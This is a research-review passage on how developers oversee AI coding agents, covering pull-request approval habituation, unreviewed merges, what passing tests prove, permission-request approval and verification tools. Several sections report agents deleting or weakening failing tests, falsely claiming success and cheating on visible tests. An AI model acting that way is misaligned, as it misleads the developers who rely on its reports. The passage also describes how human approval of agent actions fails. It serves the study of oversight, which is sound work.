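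Visual search is a weaker comparison because anyone can recognise a T among Ls once they look at it, whereas a developer can look straight at `max(versions)` and miss the fault. Paying more attention would help more with finding the T than with finding the fault. Even with money at stake, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Weighing effort against benefit can explain why people skip a check, but not why these evaluators checked and still made mistakes.

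Code also stays on the screen, while a drifting pointer was gone in ten seconds. This gives developers more chances to catch a fault, so Moray and Inagaki's point about looking away at the wrong moment applies less to them. But they may not learn about a missed fault for months, if ever. Without that feedback, they will tend to underestimate p and take a run of uneventful merges as proof that they were right not to check.

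The low-prevalence effect seems most likely to appear when someone approves many similar changes in a row and almost all of them are fine. This kind of review is more like screening luggage than debugging an unfamiliar program. Review records can show whether developers check less carefully as they get used to AI agents, but that would be a mistake only if they cut back more than improvements in the agents' code justified.

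## Does review grow more lenient as developers get used to AI agents?

During 2025, people who regularly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub began approving more and commenting less. It's unclear whether they also missed more faults, because the agents' code may have been improving at the same time. From mid-2025 to early 2026, projects merged far fewer agent changes without human review, but the only reviewer was often the developer who had asked for the change.

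### The same reviewers, early and late

Many of these studies use AIDev, a public dataset of over 900,000 GitHub pull requests that labels which ones came from coding agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev records from January to July 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

The study put each reviewer's reviews in order and split them into an early and a late half, so that approval could not appear to rise just because more lenient people had joined. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

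They also divided each person's reviews into tenths, which gives a larger contrast.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The 14.5-point rise is larger than the 6.7-point difference between halves because it compares only the first and last tenths. It may also mainly describe the most active reviewers. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same 400 people, reports nearly identical figures for tenths, based only on the 173 people who had at least 20 reviews.

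A GitHub review can approve a change, request changes or only comment, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers turned down the other 70%. One person can also review the same pull request several times. A reviewer who comments once and then approves has an approval rate of 50%, compared with 100% for one who approves immediately, though both accept the change. Part of the rise could therefore come from fewer rounds of comments before the same final decision.

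### Whether this is habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing workload may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have got into the habit of approving with less inspection. Yu and colleagues favour the third, habituation, which could be a case of automation complacency.

To test whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, they collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same code repositories. In January, 37.8% of reviews of human changes were approvals, compared with 30.7% for agent changes. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1% and the agent rate was about ten points higher. The follow-up describes the human rate as having no clear direction, but neither account shows it rising, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation. Better agents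 remain a possible explanation, since they too would raise only the agent rate.

Yu and colleagues then tried to separate experience from the passage of time. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a statistical model that predicted approval from the date and the number of agent pull requests the person had already reviewed. Approval tended to rise with experience for 65% of reviewers but had no consistent link with the date, so they conclude that the change came from experience. However, a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and the typical reviewer's 17 reviews are very little data for telling their effects apart.

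The typical size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers weren't just seeing smaller changes, though they could have been seeing easier ones. Among people who reviewed pull requests from more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, which suggests that no single agent's improvement explains the trend. But all three received updates during 2025, so all may have improved.

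None of these controls accounts for the possibility that developers were getting better at using the agents. A developer who assigns work to an agent and reviews the result may learn which tasks it does well and how to describe them. The pull requests would then improve as the developer gained experience, regardless of the date or the agent. Higher approval would be justified, but it would look the same in the records as habituation.

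Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, mostly because of how many comments reviewers wrote. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote an average of 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same did not cut back. The researchers argue that people with justified trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before.

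The number of comments depends on both how closely a reviewer looks and how much there is to find. If a change contains two things worth mentioning and a reviewer notices half of them, the reviewer leaves one comment. A fall to 0.79 comments could mean that the reviewer now notices only 40% of them, or that changes now contain 1.6 such things on average. Reviewers also have to say what they want changed when they request changes, but can approve without commenting, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers inspected every change just as closely.

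The wording of the comments doesn't settle the question either. In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues found that comments still averaged about 17.5 words and were as varied in vocabulary, as specific about the code and as likely to contain a request as before. Reviewers who had become less careful might write vaguer comments, but they could also skim the code and write precise comments about whatever they noticed.

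The median time from the opening of a pull request to the submission of its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late ones. Most of that time may be waiting, so the rise is consistent with a growing backlog and doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

### Fewer changes merged without review

Agarwal and colleagues followed 2,860 repositories that contained pull requests by both agents and people. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which had stayed at around 14%.

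They describe this trend as the opposite of habituation, but habituation could be happening at the same time. Most of the fall came after July 2025, when Yu and colleagues' records end. The two studies are also hard to compare directly because one measures whether anybody reviewed a change and the other measures what reviewers decided. In an invented example, people who review half of all changes and find 60% of the faults in them catch 30% of all faults. If they later review 88% of changes but find only 40% of the faults in them, they catch about 35% of all faults, even though the average review has become worse.

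In every month, the median project merged almost no code without review, whether an agent or a person had written it. A minority of projects produced the high overall rate of unreviewed merges, so the fall in that rate could reflect new habits in those projects or a change in which projects used agents most.

Reviewers seem to have skipped the changes they thought were safest. Of the agents' merged changes to tests, 69% had no human review, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes to the code's structure that should not alter its behaviour) and 25% of their bug fixes. Leaving tests unreviewed may be a mistake, because a weak test can let faults through in every later change that relies on it.

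The share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review depends heavily on which repositories are studied. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review, by a person or an AI tool, for 61.4% of agents' pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories. In the repositories that also had human-written pull requests, the figure was 28.9% for agents and 34.5% for humans. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. The 61.4% is therefore weak evidence that developers hold agents to a lower standard. It also includes changes that someone read and approved without writing anything.

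### Who counts as an independent reviewer

Most agent pull requests start with a developer asking for the work. Agarwal and colleagues treated that developer as the author and recorded who else took part. The table gives the average shares across projects.

| People involved in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
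| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who invoked the agent is counted as the author, 25.4% of agents' pull requests had an independent reviewer (4.6% plus 20.8%), compared with 48.0% of human ones. Counting the agent as the author makes that developer an independent reviewer and raises the agents' share to 65.5%. The same reviews then lead to the opposite conclusion, that agents' pull requests were more likely than human ones to have an independent reviewer.

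Which definition of independent review to use depends on the kind of fault. Developers may spot slips in the agent's code that an author would overlook, because they didn't write it themselves. But they are less likely to notice that they asked for the wrong thing, so only the 25.4% counts as independent review for faults in the request.

Even a comment from that developer may not be a review. Duma and colleagues sorted people's comments by purpose and found that about 26% of those on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on humans' pull requests. Some of the recorded growth in human review could therefore be developers directing the agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that has the same problem. In 278,790 review conversations, people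 went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI code than with human code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or more attempts to get the agent to do what people wanted.

### More changes for each reviewer

Reviewers may also approve more because they have less time for each change. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey drew 377 engineers and managers, of whom 325 finished it. Half said each developer opened at least 25% more pull requests than before AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Another question found that 45% considered review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe human reviewers can't keep up.

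In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of a change without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. So developers may review most AI code manually and still often judge it by whether it looks right.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records to follow 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Over roughly a year, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about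 50% of pull requests.

The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. This points more to a lack of time for the additional changes than to growing indifference. By the end, AI tools were also reviewing 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%, and people may have left some of the checking to them.

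Reviewers at this company did not seem more lenient with AI code than with other code. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. That rate can fall just because changes get longer, even if reviewers comment as much on each change as they used to.

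### Faults found after merging

If reviewers were wrong to trust agents more, the agent changes they approved should have needed more repair. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one, using AIDev records from roughly the same months as Yu and colleagues' data. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged changes had such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

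When reviewers started approving agents' changes more readily than human ones, agents' merged changes still needed more fixes. This is some evidence that the extra approval wasn't fully justified. However, the study doesn't show whether the rate of fixes to agents' changes was rising or falling. Agents opened 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes, and if agents make fixes easy, developers may repair small faults that they would have left alone in human code.

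The same study also tested whether changes that got less review needed more fixes. Across all repositories, agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a repository, however, a change with ten times as much review activity, including comments, had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and also contain more faults, not because reviewing causes faults. It is therefore hard to tell from records alone how much good a review did.

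The agents rank differently by revert rate, which is how often projects undo a change completely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for the other three agents. Yet Codex had the highest fix rate of the five in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data. Its faults may more often have justified a repair than a full revert, so a low revert rate alone does not show that reviewers were right to trust it.

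At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as human review became lighter. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality was unaffected. Revert counts leave out faults that nobody has noticed and working code that has become harder to maintain.

### Telling habituation from justified trust

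The approval rate combines the quality of the code with the care of the reviewer. In the earlier notation (w for the share of wrong changes, A for false acceptance and R for false rejection), the share of changes that reviewers approve is

w × A + (1 − w) × (1 − R).

In this invented example, reviewers always reject 20% of correct changes.

| Situation | Wrong changes submitted (w) | False acceptance rate (A) | Changes approved | Wrong among those approved |
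|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Less careful reviewers | 40% | 60% | 72% | 33% |
| Better agents | 16% | 30% | 72% | 7% |
| Both | 25% | 60% | 75% | 20% |

Less careful reviewers and better agents can raise approval by the same amount. Faults after merging become more common if reviewers are less careful and rarer if agents improve, so Yu and colleagues call defect rates after merging the cleanest test in their follow-up. But if both changes happen at once, the share of merges that are faulty can stay at 20% while reviewers miss twice as large a share of the faults as before. The flat revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied is compatible with that.

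To separate the two, researchers need to measure w and A directly. They could have experts thoroughly check a random sample of all the changes the agents submitted, including those that reviewers rejected. Repeating this would show how w and A change over time. A could still rise because the remaining faults had become subtler, so the researchers would also need to plant faults of fixed difficulty and see whether the same people catch fewer of them as they gain experience.

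In Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers' experience and the date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Randomly assigning the same changes to reviewers with different amounts of experience would solve this remaining problem. Reviewers who miss more planted faults may still be acting sensibly if faults have become rare enough and easy enough to fix. Few companies can tell whether this is so, since only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisation tracks defects that reach users.

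## What do developers check when an agent does the whole task?

When a coding agent does a whole task, the developer judges the work by the agent's plan and summary, the diff, the test results and the agent's requests for permission to act. Each of these can look right when the work is wrong. Two studies estimate that between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that pass a benchmark's tests are incorrect. In an experiment with over a thousand paid testers, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Developers who stop approving individual actions may therefore lose less protection than it seems.

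Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program tell users about new versions. The agent writes `max(versions)`, adds a test using "1.2" and "1.9", asks for permission to run it, and reports that the function finds the newest version and that all tests pass. The diff is short, the permission request is harmless and the test does pass. But these signs all depend on the assumption that comparing version numbers as text gives the right order, which is wrong because "1.10" sorts before "1.9". So together they are hardly better evidence than any one of them.

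### What developers say they review

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited people through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. The sample is not random, 64% of respondents lived in the United States, and the screening may have removed some honest answers and kept some fraudulent ones.

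Of the developers surveyed, 63% said they review agents' code by comparing it with the requirements, 56% inspect the diff and 38% rely on automated tests. Spotting problems in plausible-looking code was difficult for 51%, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount agents write. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers aren't necessarily misled by how the code looks, since they know they don't understand it.

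In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied how developers cope with this. They interviewed 17 experienced users of agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most participants put a lot of effort into instructions and plans, rarely watched the agent work, and then used shortcuts to review the result.

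One shortcut was to check the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the plan accurately described what the agent had done. Another was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One participant explained that test results are easier to review than code. Participants also skimmed the agent's summaries and the names of new functions for anything odd.

Participants tended to trust the agent when they knew little about a technology. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". That review was still largely a judgement of whether the code looked plausible. Another participant gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed, which helps only if the agents don't make the same mistake.

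Participants adjusted these habits to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, partly because a developer who asks an agent to fix something has to review the whole change again in case the agent altered something else. But the interviews can't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through. Participants also mostly gave agents small tasks, and skimming a small change is safer than skimming one that covers dozens of files.

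In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise an agent. The researchers compared the drawings with an older framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor watches the machine and judges its work at the same time. The developers treated watching and judging as separate stages. They also added a waiting stage, in which they planned another task or, in one case, watched YouTube.

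The resulting framework has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, correcting the agent with a new prompt, fixing the code by hand, and updating the instructions agents will use in future. A developer who waits sees only the finished work, so has to catch any mistakes during the review. One participant began reviewing by counting the tests that passed, then tried out the feature by hand. Trying it out could reveal more faults only if the participant did something the tests hadn't covered.

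Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, in which developers described handing much of the review to other agents. Some used models from different companies because they expected each model to miss different faults. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. The researchers had selected the threads that discussed supervision most, so the sample probably over-represents developers who think carefully about it. Neither part of the study measured which practices catch more faults.

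### What passing tests establish

When an agent writes both the code and the tests, passing tests are evidence against crashes and small mistakes, but much weaker evidence that the agent understood the request, as in the version example. A developer can reduce this problem by checking that the results the tests expect are correct.

Agents also usually run tests and revise the code until the tests pass, so a developer rarely sees a failure. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are wrong at first, 100 because of slips and 100 because of misunderstandings. The agent's tests expose 80 of the slips, which the agent fixes, but none of the misunderstandings. The developer then receives 1,000 changes that all pass, of which 120 are still wrong.

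The tests cut the share of wrong changes from 20% to 12%. But the test results can't show the developer which of the remaining changes are wrong, because all of them passed. If 98% of the remaining right changes and 20% of the wrong ones passed a separate test, about 3% of the changes that passed it would be wrong.

An agent can also make a test suite pass by weakening or removing a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted a failing one, then reported, with a tick, that it had converted the tests. The diff would have shown the deletion, but a developer who read only the summary and the test results would have had no reason to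 suspect it.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. This can't be compared with Zhang's 2%, which is a share of sessions and counts only severe cases. An agent can also leave work unfinished without trying to conceal it.

How often agents cheat depends on the model and the instructions. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (the Gemini figure is from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents who learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests cheated 33% of the time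 in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work.

Vaid's results are also a reason for caution about relying on agents to review one another, because an AI reviewer's rejection of one agent's cheat did not reliably stop others from cheating. When agents could see a teammate's rejected cheat, 34% of them cheated anyway.

An incorrect patch can also pass tests without any cheating. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool called PatchDiff to find tests on which an agent's patch behaved differently from the human fix. A difference doesn't prove that the patch is wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect. From this they estimated that 11.0% of all patches that passed the benchmark's tests were incorrect.

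When the researchers ran all the tests that the projects' developers had written, half of those 22 patches still passed. The estimate depends on a small sample and on tools from early 2025. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes, but the existing tests would be no better at catching the ones that remain.

The strengthened SWE-bench Verified tests described earlier rejected a larger share of passing patches, 19.78%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but not unusual ones. An incomplete fix is especially likely to pass a quick trial, because the developer will probably try the main case first.

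Some of the 19.78% may have been wrongly rejected. Yu and colleagues found that for 53 of the 500 tasks, the strengthened tests required behaviour specific to the human fix, so they could reject a patch that solved the problem in another way. The true share of wrong patches is therefore uncertain, but even at the lower estimate of 11.0%, passing the original tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct.

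In both studies, people wrote the original tests, so there is no particular reason to expect those tests to share an agent's misunderstanding. Tests that an agent writes for its own code will probably miss a larger share of its errors, although neither study measured this.

### Requests for permission

A diff shows what an agent wrote but not everything it did. An agent can delete data or send a password to a website without leaving a trace in the code. Many agents therefore ask for permission before they run a command or open certain files, and the developer has to predict what the action will do.

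Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and 64% often did so for at least one type.

Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully review most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey was too small to show that the two habits are unrelated. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful code reviewers could have anywhere from less than half the odds of approving actions this way to somewhat higher odds than the other respondents.

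The 61% is less alarming than it may seem because it includes developers who closely review six types of action and approve only the seventh without close review. Approving a familiar, harmless command this way is sensible, so Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake.

Respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. But 70% of respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make people more careful.

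Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous. A rise in pull-request approvals can't show it either, for the same reason.

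The company's experiment is better evidence, because it used commands already known to be dangerous. The company paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected the command, and the other 86.4% approved it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

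That decline could have happened because people get used to approving requests or become worse at noticing rare dangers. But the testers who had received 50 requests may have been working faster from the start. All the testers were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work.

Auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, judges each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). However, Anthropic was arguing for its own product and did not report a false rejection rate for either the testers or the automated check.

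In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans. Wu and colleagues ran their survey in the same weeks, and 79% of their respondents used Claude Code. Some were probably describing permission requests that they had just started to see less often.

### Whether automatic approval means less oversight

Claude Code users were moving away from approving each action even before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared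 with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped approving every action and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation, but part of the rise may come from automatic approval itself. Developers who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt the agent to correct it, when they could otherwise have done so at the next request. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more corrections.

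Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than checking their work. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons, and 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If the 32% share is the same for new and experienced users, interruptions to supply context or corrections rise only from about 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced ones.

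The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Comparing them with newcomers doesn't show how a typical user changes.

Other studies differ on how much developers watch the agent work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants rarely did so, and some of the developers whom Park and colleagues observed turned to other work while the agent ran. A developer who approves everything automatically and then leaves oversees the agent less until the review at the end.

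For developers who do keep watching, interruptions and approvals suit different problems. Wu and colleagues' respondents most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky command. A misunderstanding can develop over several minutes, so the developer has time to notice it, but approving each command separately might not reveal it at all.

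A command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can interrupt it. Automatic approval does reduce human oversight of such actions, and watching the agent can't make up for that. The testers' results suggest that a person worn down by routine approval requests wouldn't have provided much protection either. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

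## Does showing what code does improve checking?

Tools can help people judge code by showing examples of its behaviour or the values it computes, but the evidence comes from small experiments. In the clearest one, people judged AI code correctly in 84% of tasks after confirming or rejecting a few examples, compared with 40% when they were given only the programs. Showing values line by line or splitting an analysis into steps can make checking feel easier, but no experiment has clearly shown that either helps people find more faults. All of these tools also require someone to choose an input that would expose the fault.

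### Judging examples before reading code

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a tool that has the user judge examples of a program's behaviour before seeing any code. It works in six steps:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output.
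3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
4. The user answers that the test matches what they want, that it doesn't, or that the function isn't meant to handle that input. In one version, the user supplies the correct output instead.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then shows another test until it reaches a set limit.
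6. The user receives the remaining candidates, ranked by how many tests they pass, along with the tests the user approved.

To score a test in step 3, TiCoder counts how many candidates pass and how many fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. A score of 1 means that either answer will remove half the candidates. A score of 0 means that all the candidates behave the same way on that test, so the test can't help choose between them.

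Suppose a developer asks for a function that picks the newest version, and three of five candidates compare versions as text while two compare them as numbers. A test expecting "1.9" from "1.2" and "1.9" scores 0 because every candidate passes. A test expecting "1.10" from "1.9" and "1.10" scores 2/3, so TiCoder would show it first. The ranking helps least when the model makes the same mistake every time. If all five candidates compare versions as text, both tests score 0, and the developer may never see the test that exposes the mistake.

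### Whether the examples helped people

Fifteen programmers, some from Microsoft and some PhD students, chose among five programs for each of three short Python tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list. They had up to 15 minutes per task to pick the correct program or say that none was correct. GPT-3.5 had written the four wrong programs, and the fifth was a correct reference solution.

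Each participant did three tasks, each under a different condition. In one, they saw all five programs straight away. In another, they first judged whether two proposed tests should pass. In the third, they first supplied the expected output for two inputs. In these last two conditions, if they answered correctly, TiCoder removed one or two wrong programs before showing them the rest. They could run the code in every condition.

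| Measure | No tests | Judged tests | Supplied outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Self-rated mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

The improvement from 40% without tests to 84% with judged tests was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement to 64% with supplied outputs was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, and neither significantly changed the time taken. These percentages are based on few judgements. The published averages would fit 6 correct judgements out of 15 without tests, 11 out of 13 with judged tests and 11 out of 17 with supplied outputs.

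The examples may have helped people understand the task, but participants who answered correctly also had fewer wrong programs to choose from, and the experiment can't separate these effects. It also doesn't give a false acceptance rate, because choosing a wrong program and wrongly saying that none was correct both counted as errors. Fakhoury and colleagues made sure the tests would rule out at least one wrong program, which tests in ordinary use might not do.

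People can also approve a test because it looks right. For the missing-number task, the correct answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0, because the count starts from 0. Everyone who saw a test expecting 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Seeing the 0 may have reminded people of the requirement, or they may have accepted it without working out the answer. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might not have caught a test that wrongly expected 3.

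On another task, both proposed tests expected the wrong output, and everyone who judged them noticed, so participants did not simply approve whatever they saw. But if a developer approves a wrong test, TiCoder discards every correct candidate, leaving only wrong programs and a test that seems to confirm them.

### What the simulated results add

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on 591 benchmark problems without human users. They used each problem's reference solution to answer the questions, so the answers were always correct. On one of the two benchmarks, GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct for 67% of problems before any answers and for 82% after a single pass-or-fail answer.

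The paper's summary gives an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five answers. However, the detailed results for seven models average only about 33 points, even when the simulated user corrects wrong outputs. The three strongest models gained 16 to 22 points.

Real users sometimes answer wrongly, so these gains are an upper limit on what TiCoder could achieve with them. The gains show that correct answers help select a better program, which is separate from the finding about people's judgements. A newer model that usually writes correct code would leave even less room for improvement.

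### Seeing values while editing

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested LEAP, an editor that shows a program's computed values beside each line and updates them as the user edits. With this approach, called live programming, developers don't have to add print statements and rerun the code after every change.

Seventeen people took part, 15 of them students. Eight used LEAP with the values displayed. The other nine used it without them, but could still run the code and print values themselves. Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks that came with five AI suggestions:

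- In the letter-pair task, the program had to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string and settle ties alphabetically. None of the suggestions was correct.
- In the dog-data task, the program had to use pandas, a Python library for data tables, to calculate statistics about dogs of different sizes. Two of the suggestions were correct.

Six attempts to judge the suggestions failed, all by people without the display. On the letter-pair task, three of the nine people without it accepted a program that settled ties incorrectly. On the dog-data task, three of the nine ran out of time before they finished judging. These differences are encouraging, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.206 for each task).

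The experiment provides little evidence about whether live values reduce false rejections. Ferdowsi and colleagues count the failures on the dog-data task as underreliance, but running out of time is not the same as rejecting correct code. The three failures on the letter-pair task are clearer cases of overreliance. One person never ran the code, and the other two ran one suggestion on the supplied string without noticing that two pairs were tied. One of those two had relied partly on an incorrect code comment that ties were settled alphabetically.

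Five of the eight people with the display found this fault by looking at intermediate values, which showed two letter pairs with the same count. The final output was a single pair that looked reasonable, so it would not have shown them the tie.

The display significantly reduced four of five measures of mental load on the dog-data task, but none on the letter-pair task. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that most of the effort in the letter-pair task went into fixing the code. Live values can show that a fix has failed, but not what to try next.

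On the dog-data task, people with the display spent 14% of their time with the list of suggestions in focus, compared with 30% for people without it. They seem to have replaced some reading with looking at values. On a separate chart-drawing task, the two groups spent almost the same share of their time on the list (8.1% and 8.7%), perhaps because the chart already showed what each line of code did.

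Checking displayed values instead of reading the code is more reasonable when the code only has to work on one input. Participants saw the dog-data task as a one-off calculation on the table in front of them, so the displayed values covered the case that mattered. But they expected the letter-pair function to work on any string, and a developer who reads less of the code because the display shows values for one string may miss a fault that appears only with other strings.

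### Showing the steps of a data analysis

Analysts often need to check a table or number that AI-written code produced, and the intermediate tables can show where the code went wrong. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) built a prototype that displayed these tables alongside the AI's code and explanation. The 22 analysts mentioned earlier used it in 52 attempts to check an analysis.

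When the analysts had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it, they turned to the data on 17 of 31 occasions. In one task, the AI had to list the top-rated products by the cosmetics brand Nivea but left out those listed under "Nivea Men". One analyst found the omission by looking through the tables.

The displays could also mislead analysts. Another task asked how many items bought in November had been returned. "Items" meant different products, but the AI had counted individual units. One analyst worked out the expected result from the AI's explanation and code, then accepted the analysis when the table matched. The match was no evidence that the answer was right, because the expectation came from the same faulty procedure. Gu and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study shows how analysts use intermediate tables but not how many more faults the tables help them catch.

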